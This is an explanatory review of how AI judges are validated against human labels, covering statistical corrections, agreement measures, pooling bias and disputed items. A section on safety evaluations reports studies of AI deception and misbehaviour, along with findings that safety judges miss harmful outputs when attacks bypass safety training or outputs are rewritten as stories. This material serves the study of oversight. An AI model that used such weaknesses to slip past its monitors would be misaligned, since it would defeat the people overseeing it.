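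Gao and colleagues tested the method on six sets of machine translations. Intervals from one language-model judge alone contained the true difference between systems only about 30% of the time, instead of the intended 95%. Adding human scores brought this close to 95% and gave narrower intervals than human scores alone. Having the two systems translate different texts instead of the same ones raised the variance by 11% to 167% on average, depending on the dataset. With few labels, the usual significance test too often found differences that did not exist. For small samples, Gao and colleagues suggest a permutation test, which compares the observed result with the results of randomly reversing the signs of the differences.

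### What the labelled sample must look like

Prediction-powered inference makes no assumption about how the judge works, but its basic form assumes that the labelled answers come from the same distribution as the rest, which random selection ensures. The shop must also not tune the judge's instructions on the labelled answers, because the judge would then make fewer mistakes on them than on the others. The method also assumes that the labels are correct.

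Suppose staff instead label 100 good answers and 100 bad ones, to study the judge's mistakes better. The judge wrongly fails 10 and wrongly passes 20, so the average difference becomes −0.05 and the estimate falls to 57%. The sensitivity and specificity formula still gives 60%, because neither rate depends on the share of good answers in the sample. Lee and colleagues confirmed this in simulations, and it is their main reason for preferring the older formula despite its wider intervals. The older formula suits a shop that labeled its answers when the chatbot was worse, provided the judge still makes the same mistakes. With a fresh random sample, prediction-powered inference is the better choice.

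The judge's scores can also help to choose the sample. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, sorted answers into ten bins by the judge's score. They used people's labels for a quarter of the answers, drawn from each bin in proportion to its size, and weighted the bins by size when averaging the labels. They tried this on three sets of human preferences and 19 question-answering systems. Ignoring the bins made the mean squared error larger, in one case nearly three times as large. After binning, even the best possible linear correction reduced the error by only another 1% to 5%. Binning and correction use much the same information from the judge's scores, and binning is simpler.

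Taking more labels from bins where the judge seems unsure halved the error for one of the 19 systems but raised it by 72% for another. The judge gave nearly perfect scores to a group of the second system's answers, so the rule assigned that group five labels instead of 25, but people accepted only 77% of those answers.

### Causal Judge Evaluation

*Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) extended these methods to judges that give graded scores and to several systems at once. The study used 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena and collected answers from five systems: Llama 3.3 70B, the same model with a different random seed, the same model with a modified system prompt, the larger Llama 3.1 405B, and a deliberately unhelpful version. A cheap judge, GPT-4.1-nano, scored every answer. GPT-5, which cost about 16 times as much, supplied the trusted scores that human raters would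 normally provide. The experiment therefore measures how well a cheap judge can reproduce GPT-5's scores and does not directly measure agreement with people.

The method first fits a curve that converts the judge's scores into expected trusted scores, using a labelled sample as small as 5% of the data. The curve can also account for answer length. The method then converts all the judge's scores, averages them, and adds the average error remaining on the labelled sample, much as in prediction-powered inference.

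For the four ordinary systems, conversion cut the typical error from 8.3 to 2.3 points on a 100-point scale. The 95% intervals from raw judge scores never contained the true value in 50 runs. After conversion, intervals that treated the learned curve as exact still contained the true value only 15% to 52% of the time. Landesberg and Narayan got close to 95% by adding the remaining average error, and by repeatedly resampling the data and relearning the curve so that the intervals included the curve's uncertainty.

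The benefit for ranking was smaller. The raw judge already ordered 91% of system pairs correctly, and the best version of the method raised this to 94% on average. With all the prompts and 5% of the trusted labels, it reached 99%, at a cost of about $4 instead of $55. The $4 figure holds only if one labelled sample can serve all five systems, and it excludes the cost of checking this.

The main check is to label 50 to 200 answers from each new system and test whether the average error after conversion is zero. Three systems passed, but the unhelpful one failed because its converted scores were 31 points too high. It still ranked last, so Landesberg and Narayan would report its rank but not its score. A pass is limited evidence, since errors in opposite directions can cancel out.

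Two further checks test for poor coverage, meaning that the available data barely include the kind of answer under evaluation. One warns when more than 5% of a new system's scores lie outside the range of the labelled sample, where the curve has no data to support it. The other applies when a team reweights old answers instead of generating new ones, giving more weight to those the new system would have been likely to write. At least 70% of the old answers should be typical of the new system. The rerun of the same model reached 80%, but the other systems reached 19% to 49%. Reweighting ordered 47% of pairs correctly, slightly worse than guessing, even though a standard check on the weights had shown no problem. Unreliable probability estimates from the model provider contributed to the failure.

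Landesberg and Narayan also compared their method with Lee and colleagues' on 9,999 preference pairs. When the labelled sample matched the rest, Landesberg and Narayan's intervals were nine times narrower, partly because a pass-or-fail verdict discards information that a graded score keeps. They then changed the share of wins in the labelled sample while leaving it at about 51% in the test data. Their own estimate was 14 points too low when the sample had 30% wins and 14 points too high when it had 70%. The average bias of Lee and colleagues' correction, which uses sensitivity and specificity, stayed below one point throughout.

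## Studies comparing judges with human labels

The corrections described so far need human labels for the shop's own answers, and those labels are expensive. To save money, the shop might choose a judge that researchers have already compared with people. Many studies report such comparisons.

### The same judges on three benchmarks

One of the largest comparisons comes from Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*. In March and April 2026 they had 21 judges from nine providers choose between pairs of answers from three benchmarks. They repeated many of the runs and showed many pairs in both orders, which brought the total to about 541,000 judgments. The labels in the three benchmarks record different things:

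| Benchmark | Pairs | What the label records | Range of the judges' kappas | Average gap between raw agreement and kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 2,391 | Which answer people preferred, or a tie | 0.38 to 0.51 | 39 points |
| JudgeBench | 350 | Which answer is objectively correct | 0.27 to 0.88 | 24 points |
| RewardBench | 2,981 | Which answer the dataset marks as "chosen" over a "rejected" one | 0.62 to 0.90 | 10 points |

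On MT-Bench, raw agreement exceeded kappa by 33.8 to 41.3 points for every judge. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest kappa, 0.511, with 84.9% raw agreement. Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to chance agreement, which they put at about one-third because there are three possible labels. That would explain only part of the gap, because 84.9% raw agreement with one-third chance agreement gives a kappa of 0.77.

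Most of the remaining gap probably comes from ties. The raw figure of 85% leaves out every pair that people called a tie, while kappa apparently includes them. A kappa of 0.511 corresponds to agreement on about 67% of all pairs, close to the 66% that Zheng and colleagues reported for GPT-4 in 2023 when they counted ties.

The ranking of judges also depended on the benchmark. Llama 3.3 70B came fifth on MT-Bench and 20th on JudgeBench, and 11 of the 21 judges moved by at least four places between benchmarks. (The paper's abstract gives the largest shift as 14 places, but its table of ranks shows 15.) Some of these shifts mean little, because neighbouring judges on MT-Bench differed in kappa by only 0.006 on average. But there were also larger differences. Three successive OpenAI models, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4, had almost identical kappas on MT-Bench (0.451, 0.451 and 0.457) but rising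 kappas on JudgeBench (0.309, 0.487 and 0.606), so a team that used only MT-Bench would have missed two years of improvement in OpenAI's judges.

Norman and colleagues also checked whether judges favour an answer because of its position. They showed each pair in both orders, so a judge without position bias would choose the first answer half the time. They measured the bias as the distance from one half. Two judges had a bias above 0.10 and retest reliability above 0.95, meaning that they gave nearly the same verdicts when shown the same pair in the same order. Qwen 3 8B had a reliability of 0.992 and a bias of 0.192, so it chose one position about 69% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a reliability of 0.988 and a bias of 0.125. The larger Gemini 2.5 Pro had a bias of only 0.002, so models from the same family can differ in position bias.

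A preference for longer answers, by contrast, had almost disappeared. The correlation between the verdict and the difference in length was below 0.011 for all 21 judges. Norman and colleagues used only one set of instructions and warn against generalising. Their measure also doesn't separate length from quality, so it could miss a preference for padding if the longer answers in the set were worse.

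From these results they derived a validation protocol with five steps:

1. Report kappa or Krippendorff's alpha beside raw agreement, and treat the chance-corrected figure as the main result.
2. Show every pair in both orders and report the position bias.
3. Measure retest reliability over at least three independent runs, with the model's randomness setting at zero and stored responses switched off.
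4. Test the judge on at least two benchmarks, one whose labels record preferences and one whose labels record correctness.
5. If retest reliability exceeds 0.95, confirm that position bias is below 0.10 before calling the judge reliable.

These steps take little work and would have exposed the faults in Qwen 3 8B. But the limit in the last step is loose, because a judge can choose the first answer almost 60% of the time and still pass. A bigger weakness is that no step requires labels from the user's own task, so the shop's first judge could have passed all five without anyone noticing that it had never been given the returns policy.

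### Judges with a reference answer

Comparing an answer with a correct one is much easier for judges than working out what is correct. In 2024, Thakur and colleagues chose a task that required only this comparison, so that people would hardly ever disagree. They asked nine language models 400 trivia questions and had eleven judges and two simple text-matching formulas mark the answers against a list of accepted ones. Individual people agreed with the majority verdict at a Scott's pi of 0.96. The best judge, Llama-3 70B, scored 0.88, and only two others came close to it. Many judges sometimes marked an answer wrong even when it was identical to the reference.

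A year later, *Judge's Verdict* repeated the exercise with harder questions and 54 judges. Three trained annotators and every judge compared 1,994 answers with reference answers and scored each as wrong, partly right or right. The first test required a correlation of at least 0.80 with the annotators' average score, and 36 judges passed. The second test compared each judge's average kappa with the three annotators to the annotators' average kappa with one another. For 23 judges, the average was within one standard deviation of the annotators' own. Four others were above that range, meaning they agreed with the annotators even more closely, and the study calls them "super-consistent". These 27 judges form its top tier.

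Super-consistency may be good or bad. Annotators make occasional slips, so a judge that made none would agree with each of them more than they agree with one another. A judge that ignored subtleties over which careful readers differ might get the same result, and *Judge's Verdict* acknowledges that its data cannot distinguish the two. The category also may not mean much. The highest kappa in the group was 0.813, against 0.801 between people. One member, Bagel-34B, had a kappa of 0.804, while GPT-4.5 had a higher kappa of 0.806 but was classed as human-like. With a cut-off of 1.5 standard deviations instead of one, the super-consistent group would be empty.

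The more useful finding for the shop is that the same model can perform very differently on another test. Llama 3.3 70B was among the human-like judges, with a kappa of 0.786, but Norman and colleagues measured 0.283 for it on JudgeBench, where a judge must decide which of two answers is correct. The studies differ in other ways too, but the reference answer is the most likely explanation for the gap. If so, writing reference answers for common questions might help the shop more than renting a stronger judge. Newer models were not always better at this task. GPT-5-chat had a kappa of 0.720 and missed the top tier, while the much older Llama-3 70B was one of the four super-consistent judges.

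### Two judges that agree with each other

Two automated judges can agree with each other more than either agrees with people, so comparing them is a poor substitute for checking against human labels. The scores of the two small judges that Tiwari tested correlated at 0.53 with each other, but at only 0.28 (LLaMA-3-8B) and 0.34 (Qwen2.5-7B) with people's average score. If the quality that people saw had been the only influence the judges shared, their scores would have correlated at about 0.28 × 0.34, or roughly 0.10, so they evidently shared other influences. LLaMA scored answers 23 points too high on average and Qwen almost 10, so they may have been lenient towards many of the same answers or responded to the same irrelevant features.

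All 300 answers came from a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, which is tiny by current standards, and many were probably poor. Judges that work well on ordinary answers might do badly on these. The results also varied by subject. In mathematics, the correlation with human judgments was 0.51 for Qwen and 0.03 for LLaMA, while in writing both were below 0.16. These figures are rough because each subject had only 60 answers, but the gap in mathematics is too large to be due to chance.

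### Variation between tasks

*LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues, 2024) provides the broadest evidence on how much the task matters. The study covered 20 datasets with more than 70,000 human-labelled items and gave 11 models the human raters' instructions, where these were available. The table shows some results for GPT-4o, which had the highest average agreement with people. The last column gives the agreement between a single rater and the pooled label, where the dataset allowed an estimate.

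| Task | Measure | GPT-4o and people | One rater and the pooled label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which answer follows the instructions | Kappa | 0.84 | – |
| The same, with pairs designed to mislead | Kappa | 0.58 | – |
| Whether a summary is factually consistent | Kappa | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Quality of recipes | Spearman | 0.78 | 0.65 |
| English–German translation, 2020 data | Spearman | 0.63 | 0.81 |
| Quality of chat replies | Kappa | 0.05 | 0.58 |
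| Safety in medical conversations | Kappa | 0.01 | – |
| Safety of chatbot conversations | Kappa | −0.24 | 0.27 |

Agreement was lowest on safety. On the chatbot conversations in the last row, all six models with detailed results agreed with people less often than chance would predict. Bavaresco and colleagues attribute this partly to safety training, which made some models refuse to give a verdict. They replaced the missing verdicts with random ones, which would pull kappa towards zero but cannot explain values below it. The judges must have differed systematically from the raters in what they labelled unsafe. The raters did not agree well with each other either.

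On tasks with numerical or graded scores, every model agreed more with non-experts than with experts. Bavaresco and colleagues suggest that non-experts and models may both rely on surface features, though they call this speculative. The models also agreed with people more on human-written text than on text from other models, which is a problem because judges mostly score model output. Neither worked examples nor step-by-step reasoning reliably improved agreement.

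These models are obsolete, and current judges would probably score higher on many of the datasets. But Norman and colleagues' 2026 results show that scores still vary between tasks. Bavaresco and colleagues recommend checking a judge against human labels from the task at hand before using it, the step missing from the five-step protocol.

### Judges in safety evaluations

Researchers also use judges to count how often a model helps with harmful requests or deceives people. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), a benchmark of eight kinds of bad behaviour, used two judges to score about five million responses. The researchers checked both judges against human labels and compared them with each other. Kappa between the judges averaged 0.80 across the eight kinds. It was above 0.88 for abusive content, dangerous content, discrimination and anti-human values, but only 0.69 for chemical, biological,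 radiological and nuclear topics, and 0.61 for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear).

Judges that mark responses as harmful or harmless usually do well on ordinary test sets. In *Omni-SafetyBench* (2025), which tests models that process sound and images, the majority verdicts of five judges and of three people on harmfulness agreed with a kappa of 0.78. *IndicSafeEval* (2026) found kappas of 0.81 to 0.84 in Hindi, Bengali and Marathi. These results are far better than those Bavaresco and colleagues obtained with older models, although the datasets differ too much for a direct comparison.

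Deception is harder to label because annotators often have to infer what a model knew or intended. In *Four Bridges* (2026), a game for several AI agents, three annotators classified the agents' behaviour with an agreement (alpha) of only 0.71. In *Lies We Can See* (2026), people and a judge labelled deceptive acts in the logs of another game. Agreement (kappa) was 0.79 between people and 0.71 between people and the judge.

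Many of these checks use few human labels. *Four Bridges* used only 24 of its 392 runs for its check. In *Bloom*, Anthropic researchers Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) compared 11 judges with human scores on 40 transcripts of possible misbehaviour. Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest Spearman correlation with the human scores, 0.86, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 0.75. But the researchers had refined the judging prompts by studying these two models' mistakes, which they say probably contributed to the models' lead.

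*SWE-DeceptionBench* (2026), which tests for deception in software work, chose its judge from three candidates by their agreement with 100 human labels. The best, Kimi-K2.6, agreed with 94% of them, though with so few labels the 95% confidence interval runs from about 88% to 97%. The two researchers who labelled the responses initially agreed with each other on 91%, and a third settled the rest. One of the two was right in each disagreement, so on average they matched the final labels 95.5% of the time. This is a fairer comparison for the judge than 91%, which would make it look better than a person, because the judge's 94% also measures agreement with the final labels. The 95.5% is slightly inflated, though, because the researchers' own labels helped determine the final ones.

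*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) had only 60 labelled items but used them more carefully. The researchers developed the judging prompt on 30 items, and annotators labelled the other 30 only after the prompt was final. To qualify, a judge needed a kappa of at least 0.70 on each half, and people could reject at most 15% of the lies it reported. Only GPT-5.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 qualified. GPT-5.1's kappa was 0.80 on the first half and 0.83 on the second, so there was no sign that the prompt was overfitted to the first half.

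Some studies describe their judges too favourably. *MHSafeEval* (2026) reports "strong alignment" between its judge and two experts who decided whether a counsellor's reply was harmful. Raw agreement was 78% to 87%, but kappa was only 0.33 to 0.39. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.86 between a judge and one annotator on unsafe compliance, but the researchers had deliberately included extra unsafe responses in the labelled sample, which tends to raise kappa. The same judge agreed with a second judge 95.2% of the time, but their kappa was only 0.67, which implies that the two judges marked only about 8% of the responses they were compared on as unsafe.

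In a safety evaluation, the direction of the judge's errors also matters. *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025) compared a judge with two experts on 270 responses and found 36 disagreements. In 26 of these, the judge missed a harmful response. The other published figures imply that about 195 responses were harmful, so the judge missed around 13% of them. The study instead reports a false negative rate of 9.6%, or one violation in ten, because it divides the 26 misses by all 270 responses. It rightly concludes that the models it tested are probably less safe than their scores suggest.

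### New outputs, new definitions and later dates

Several studies of safety judges suggest that good agreement with people on one set of outputs often does not carry over to another.

Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, changed only the style of the responses. They had a language model rewrite 100 human-labelled responses, half of them harmful, as bullet points, news reports or stories. A human annotator relabelled the new versions and agreed with the original labels at least 99% of the time. The judge from HarmBench, a standard safety benchmark, missed 12% of the harmful responses in their original form and 36% when they were rewritten as stories. LLaMA Guard's miss rate hardly changed, and bullet points made all four judges slightly more accurate. The rise from 12% to 36% is 12 more mistakes among 50 harmful responses, which is still a large change given that the rewriting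 hardly affected the human labels.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested judges on model outputs produced under attacks meant to bypass safety training. Researchers often use judges to evaluate such outputs, and the judges' developers had reported high agreement with people. The study collected 6,642 human labels for outputs from four models. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless outputs, the four judges were only slightly more accurate than chance. Their accuracy depended on the combination of model and attack. When requests were not disguised, for example, the HarmBench judge correctly labeled 45% of one model's outputs and 58% of another's. For some kinds of request, the judges agreed almost unanimously on the wrong label.

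The selection of outputs explains part of this poor result. People labelled only outputs that another automated judge, StrongREJECT, had already flagged as harmful. That removed most of the plain refusals, which any judge would have marked correctly. The four judges would therefore have been more accurate across all the outputs. But researchers count the flagged outputs as successful attacks, so mistakes among them matter most. Methods that try many versions of a request produced especially many false alarms. On one model, the method with the highest reported success rate had the lowest after the researchers corrected for false alarms.

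Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, gave 13 judges new context or a new definition of safety. The judges could use new information, but were unlikely to change their verdicts when it conflicted with their existing standard of safety. A judge could therefore agree with human labels on a public benchmark but fail to apply a company's own policy, even when that policy is in its instructions.

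A judge that works in one domain may be erratic in another. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, had six judges assess the same responses in six languages. Verdicts were fairly stable for violence and similar topics but much less stable for advice in regulated fields such as finance. On regulated advice, one judge gave the same safety verdict across languages 98.7% of the time, yet its alpha was 0.09, because it called almost everything safe and its few "unsafe" verdicts usually changed when the response was translated. The study had no human labels, so it measures only consistency, although verdicts that change with translation cannot all be right.

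A single comparison also measures agreement only at the time it was run. Norman and colleagues completed their runs within five weeks and had not repeated them, so their figures can't show whether the judges drifted later. The human labels also become outdated. MT-Bench's labels record what people thought of chatbots in 2023, and a judge that matches them in 2026 may not predict well what the shop's customers think of its chatbot now.

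## When human raters disagree with one another

A judge's agreement with human labels means little without a human baseline, which is how well a single rater agrees with the same labels. In Bavaresco and colleagues' comparison, GPT-4o matched the pooled label better than a single rater did on recipes, but much worse on translations. The baseline is easy to calculate in a way that favours the judge.

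### How pooling favours the judge

Suppose three members of the shop's staff label every answer, and the shop uses the majority verdict as the pooled label. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that every answer has a correct verdict, and that each person reaches it 80% of the time and makes mistakes independently of the others. Two people then agree on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of answers. The majority is right on 89.6%, because two people usually outvote one person's slip. A judge that is also right 80% of the time agrees with the majority on

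0.8 × 0.896 + 0.2 × 0.104 = 74%

The judge is exactly as accurate as each member of staff, yet it seems to agree with people (74%) more than they agree with one another (68%). Even a judge that was right only 73% of the time would match the 68%. That figure is lower because two people's mistakes reduce it, while mostly the judge's mistakes reduce the 74%.

To make the comparison fair, the shop can ask a fourth person to label the answers and score that person against the majority of the first three. The fourth person also gets 74%. Or the shop can compare the judge with one person at a time, as Zheng and colleagues did with GPT-4. The judge then gets 68%, the same as one person compared with another.

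### Three benchmarks scored again

*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) applied both remedies to three published comparisons from software engineering. The largest had three human ratings for each of 1,163 short descriptions of code, scored for adequacy, conciseness and fluency. In the second, six volunteers scored 400 commit messages, which are programmers' notes on a change, on how well they described the change and how well they explained the reason for it. In the smallest, nine students scored 124 pieces of code for readability. For each comparison, the paper used the judge that the original study had found best, which was GPT-4-turbo for the descriptions, GPT-4 for the commit messages and Mistral Large for readability.

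The human baseline is the agreement between each rater's scores and the median of the other raters' scores. All figures in the table are Krippendorff's alpha.

| What people scored | Judge and pooled label | Raters with one another | Held-out rater and the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Java descriptions: adequacy | 0.58 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Java descriptions: conciseness | 0.45 | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| Java descriptions: fluency | 0.22 | 0.49 | 0.52 |
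| Python descriptions: adequacy | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| Python descriptions: conciseness | 0.32 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| Python descriptions: fluency | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| Commit messages: the change | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.65 |
| Commit messages: the reason | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Readability of code | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.40 |

The usual comparison, between the first two columns, puts the judge ahead of people in the last two rows. Compared with a held-out rater, the judge is behind in all nine rows. Seven of these gaps are statistically significant. The gap for reasons is only 0.03, and the gap for readability could be due to chance because there are so few items. People were also ahead in every row when the judge was compared with individual raters.

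For the code descriptions, the held-out baseline is only slightly higher than the raters' agreement with one another. Holding out one of three ratings leaves two, and taking the median of two removes little random error, so a team that wants this kind of baseline should have at least four people label the same answers.

### Disputed items

A single figure for a whole benchmark combines clear items with disputed ones. All six volunteers gave the same score to only 8.5% of the commit messages when rating the description of the change, and to 21% when rating the reason for it. On about half the messages, their scores differed by two points or more.

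On such disputed items, the AI judges often seemed better than people. When GPT-4 rated the reasons in disputed commit messages, its agreement with the pooled label was 0.63, while the raters' agreement with one another was 0.40. Pooling explains most of this difference, since a held-out rater reached 0.57. But when GPT-4-turbo rated the adequacy of disputed code descriptions, its agreement was 0.43 higher than even the held-out baseline in both programming languages.

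The way researchers select disputed items can produce such a lead. Suppose two staff members label 400 answers and the shop sets aside the ones they disagree on. By definition, the two agree on 0% of these answers. A coin agrees with each of them half the time, so it seems to do better than both. The disputed answers need not be difficult. In the earlier example, every answer was equally hard, and two people still disagreed on 32% of them because they made independent mistakes. Selecting disputed answers lowers the agreement of the people whose labels determined the selection, but not that of an outsider.

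He and colleagues measured this effect by holding out one of the three human ratings and scoring it as though a judge had produced it. They used the other two ratings to identify disputed descriptions. The held-out rating beat the baseline by 0.48 in Java and 0.39 in Python, while GPT-4-turbo beat it by only 0.26 and 0.30 on the same items. By this standard, an ordinary person would appear to exceed human performance by more than the model does.

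Six people rated the commit messages, which allowed a different control. Three of them determined which messages counted as disputed, and the other three supplied both the labels and the human baseline. Averaged over all 20 ways of dividing the six, GPT-4's lead on reasons was practically nothing, at 0.03. A company that relied on the raw figures might hand its disputed cases to the judge, although there is no good evidence that the judge handles them better than people. He et al. recommend that people keep reviewing disputed cases.

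### Newer judges on the same labels

He and colleagues also tried Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, along with CodeVisionary and SE-Jury, which each combine several verdicts from a smaller model. Each matched the pooled label more closely than the original judge in at most four of the nine rows, so none was consistently better. The three large models beat GPT-4 on descriptions of the change (0.45 to 0.54, against 0.41) but did worse on reasons (0.60 to 0.64, against 0.75).

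This evidence against the newer models is weaker than it seems, because each original study picked the judge that best matched these same labels from several candidates, and the newer models had to use prompts chosen in the same way. Still, a team cannot assume that a stronger model will agree more closely with its raters. The newer judges did well only on readability, where CodeVisionary (0.52) and SE-Jury (0.46) scored above the held-out rater (0.40), though chance could explain the difference.

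For ranking judges, He and colleagues propose a single score, Human-Ceiling Agreement (HCA), which is 0 for random scoring and 1 for a typical human rater:

HCA = Σ w(r − d) / Σ w(r − c)

For each item, c is the average distance between two people's scores, d is the average distance between the judge's score and a person's, and r is the average distance between a random score and a person's. The weight w is r − c, or zero if people disagree more than random scores would. He and colleagues give an example with three items scored from 1 to 5:

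| People's scores | c | r | Weight | Judge's score | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 5, 5 | 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 4 | 1.00 |
| 4, 4, 3 | 0.67 | 1.33 | 0.67 | 4 | 0.33 |
| 1, 3, 5 | 2.67 | 1.73 | 0 | any | – |

The numerator is 2.67 and the denominator is 4.44, so the judge's HCA is 0.60. On the real benchmarks, GPT-4 reached 0.87 for reasons, while GPT-4-turbo's scores on code descriptions ranged from 0.29 to 0.66. Because of the weights, disputed items barely affect HCA. Raters disagreed about reasons for half the commit messages, but those messages carried only 17% of the weight, so a team should report the judge's agreement on disputed items separately.

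### More than one defensible label

A single rater can also find two labels reasonable for the same item, because the context is missing or the definition is vague. If the chatbot tells an annoyed customer, "As I said, the deadline was 14 days," many people would accept either "rude" or "not rude" as a label. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) call this rating indeterminacy in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*. They argue that when it occurs, requiring raters to pick a single label can lead a team to choose the wrong judge.

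Suppose 40 of 100 replies could reasonably count as either polite or rude, and staff call them polite when they have to choose. Judge A also accepts both labels for those 40 but picks "rude" when it has to choose. It agrees with staff about the other 60, so its measured agreement is 60%. Judge B accepts only "polite" for those 40 and mislabels five of the others, so its measured agreement is 95%. Suppose the shop then wants somebody to check every reply that a customer could reasonably find rude. If it asks the judges for every reasonable label, Judge A picks out exactly the replies that staff would, while Judge B is wrong about 45 of the 100.

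When raters must pick a single label, nobody can tell from their choices how many would have accepted both. If half the raters call a reply rude, half may be sure it is rude and half sure it is polite. Or 35% may be sure each way, while the remaining 30% accept both labels and split evenly. Guerdan and colleagues proved that infinitely many such combinations fit the same forced choices unless the task tells raters what to do when both labels apply, for instance by adding a "maybe" option reserved for that case.

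Guerdan and colleagues then tested eight judges on 11 rating tasks, asking each judge both for a single label (forced choice) and for every label it considered reasonable. On a task about toxic comments, Claude Sonnet 3.5 ranked first under forced choice and Mistral Small ranked seventh. When they allowed for several reasonable labels, Mistral Small was the best judge, and Claude Sonnet 3.5 was 30% less consistent with human decisions about what to filter out.

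The existing datasets recorded only one label per rater, so Guerdan and colleagues had to assume how often a rater who chose the negative label would also have accepted the positive one. They tried a range of probabilities taken from the judges' own behaviour, which varied widely, from 0.1 for one judge to 0.53 for another when rating the fluency of summaries. When the probability was below about 0.2 to 0.3, the best measure based on forced choices selected judges almost as good as those selected with all reasonable labels. That measure compares the full spread of labels instead of the majority. The experiment shows that forced choice can lead researchers to pick a poor judge, but how often this happens depends on how real raters behave.

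A team with a large set of single labels can correct for this by asking raters for both kinds of label on only about 100 items and using these to estimate how people resolve doubtful cases. In the experiments, this worked nearly as well as having every reasonable label for every item. The method takes more effort from raters, who must consider each label in turn.

### Whether people and judges find the same items hard

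Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, found little support for having several judges score every answer and sending staff only those with erratic scores. The shop could do this if judges struggled with the same answers as people. The study compared eight people with 17 small judges (at most 14 billion parameters) on 1,600 news summaries. Both groups scored each summary from 1 to 5 for coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance.

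Cong and colleagues used a Rasch model, a tool from educational testing that separates the quality of a piece of work from the strictness of whoever marks it. For two neighbouring scores, c and c + 1, the model assumes that

log [P(c + 1) / P(c)] = quality − rater's strictness − criterion's strictness − threshold

where the threshold is how difficult it is to move from the lower score to the higher. The fitted model gives an expected score for every rating. An item counts as hard for a group if the group's actual scores are, on average, far from the expected ones.

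Human and AI judges' estimates of quality had a Spearman correlation of 0.37, but their measures of hardness correlated at only 0.09. When only the three expert raters and the seven largest AI judges were included, the correlation for quality rose to 0.69, while the correlation for hardness stayed at 0.09. Consistency with the article was hard in 75% of cases for the AI judges and 51% for people, whereas coherence was hard in 35% of cases for the AI judges and 57% for people. Small models may struggle more with checking a summary against its source, while people may disagree more about what makes a text coherent.

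The correlation of 0.09 probably understates how much the two groups have in common. With only three or eight people per summary, chance strongly affects each summary's estimated hardness, which lowers any correlation. The model also gives each summary a single quality level for all four criteria, so a fluent summary full of false claims would look hard even if every rater recognised both its fluency and its errors.

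Cong and colleagues tried to use features such as text length and the number of digits to predict which items would be easy for people but hard for judges. Given one such item and one other, their predictor ranks the two correctly about 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The predictor is too weak to show which answers staff can safely skip, so the shop would still need to check a random sample.

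### Expert judgment of research proposals

Raters may disagree even more when they are experts in a subject with few settled answers. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could predict which of two proposals for AI safety research an experienced researcher would prefer. Ten researchers, with six months to four years of experience, scored 135 proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. Four of them read each proposal, scored it individually from 1 to 5, discussed it in pairs and then revised their scores. Baig and colleagues checked each researcher's preferences against those of the other pair, who had taken no part in that discussion.

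Researchers' preferences between two proposals matched 53% of the time before discussion, hardly better than chance, and 49% afterwards. When a researcher was strongly confident in a preference, agreement was 59% before discussion and 68% after it. Agreement rose to around 80% when that researcher had also scored the two proposals at least two points apart. The final benchmark has 92 pairs that meet these conditions, and Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would match the label on 77% of them.

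The best of 19 models, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched 60% of the labels. The average was 52%, and if all 19 had guessed independently, the best would typically have scored about 60% too. Fable 5 improved from 48% to 60% when allowed to reason longer, which suggests some real ability, but 92 pairs are too few to be sure. The tested models released after Fable 5 did no better. Kimi K3 matched 59% and Claude Opus 5 matched 51%.

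The size of the gap between models and experts is uncertain. Anthropic's blog post on the benchmark gives a higher human figure, 83%, for the 50 pairs in which another researcher had scored both proposals. But four proposals appear in ten pairs each. Without them, the human estimate falls to 70% and Fable 5 scores 62%, so the gap shrinks from 17 points to 8. One researcher supplied about 40% of the labels, so the test partly measures how well a model predicts that person's taste.

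Some of the models' errors came from misapplying the instructions. Both the researchers and the models had a rubric that required them to judge a proposal on its merits and not on how well it answered the question that had prompted it, but the models often judged the fit with the question anyway. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, five leading models improved by an average of 17 points on pairs of proposals written for the same question, though there were only 18 such pairs.

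A commenter on the *TASTE* post on LessWrong objected that neither the researchers nor Fable 5 had enough time or resources to form a considered opinion. By the commenter's estimate, the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and Fable 5 used few tokens and could not search the web. Baig and colleagues' analysis partly supports the objection. A language model classified the recorded discussions and attributed 32% of disagreements to a researcher misreading the proposal, finding it confusing or not knowing about earlier work. More time would probably have prevented many of these. But the model attributed 23% to different expectations about the facts, such as whether a technique would work in new settings, and 21% to different weights given to importance, novelty and feasibility. An experiment might settle the disagreements about facts, but more reading would not settle how much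 weight novelty should get.

### When a judge may know more than the raters

Human labels can show that a judge reproduces the judgments of a particular group, but they are much less useful for showing that it is more accurate than the group. In the earlier example, where staff were right 80% of the time, a judge that was always right would agree with the majority on 90% of answers, above the human baseline of 74%. A score above the baseline can therefore be a sign of greater accuracy, but only if people make their mistakes independently. If all the staff misremember the deadline for returning sale items, a judge that applies the right deadline will disagree with all of them on those answers and score lower than a judge that makes the same mistake they do.

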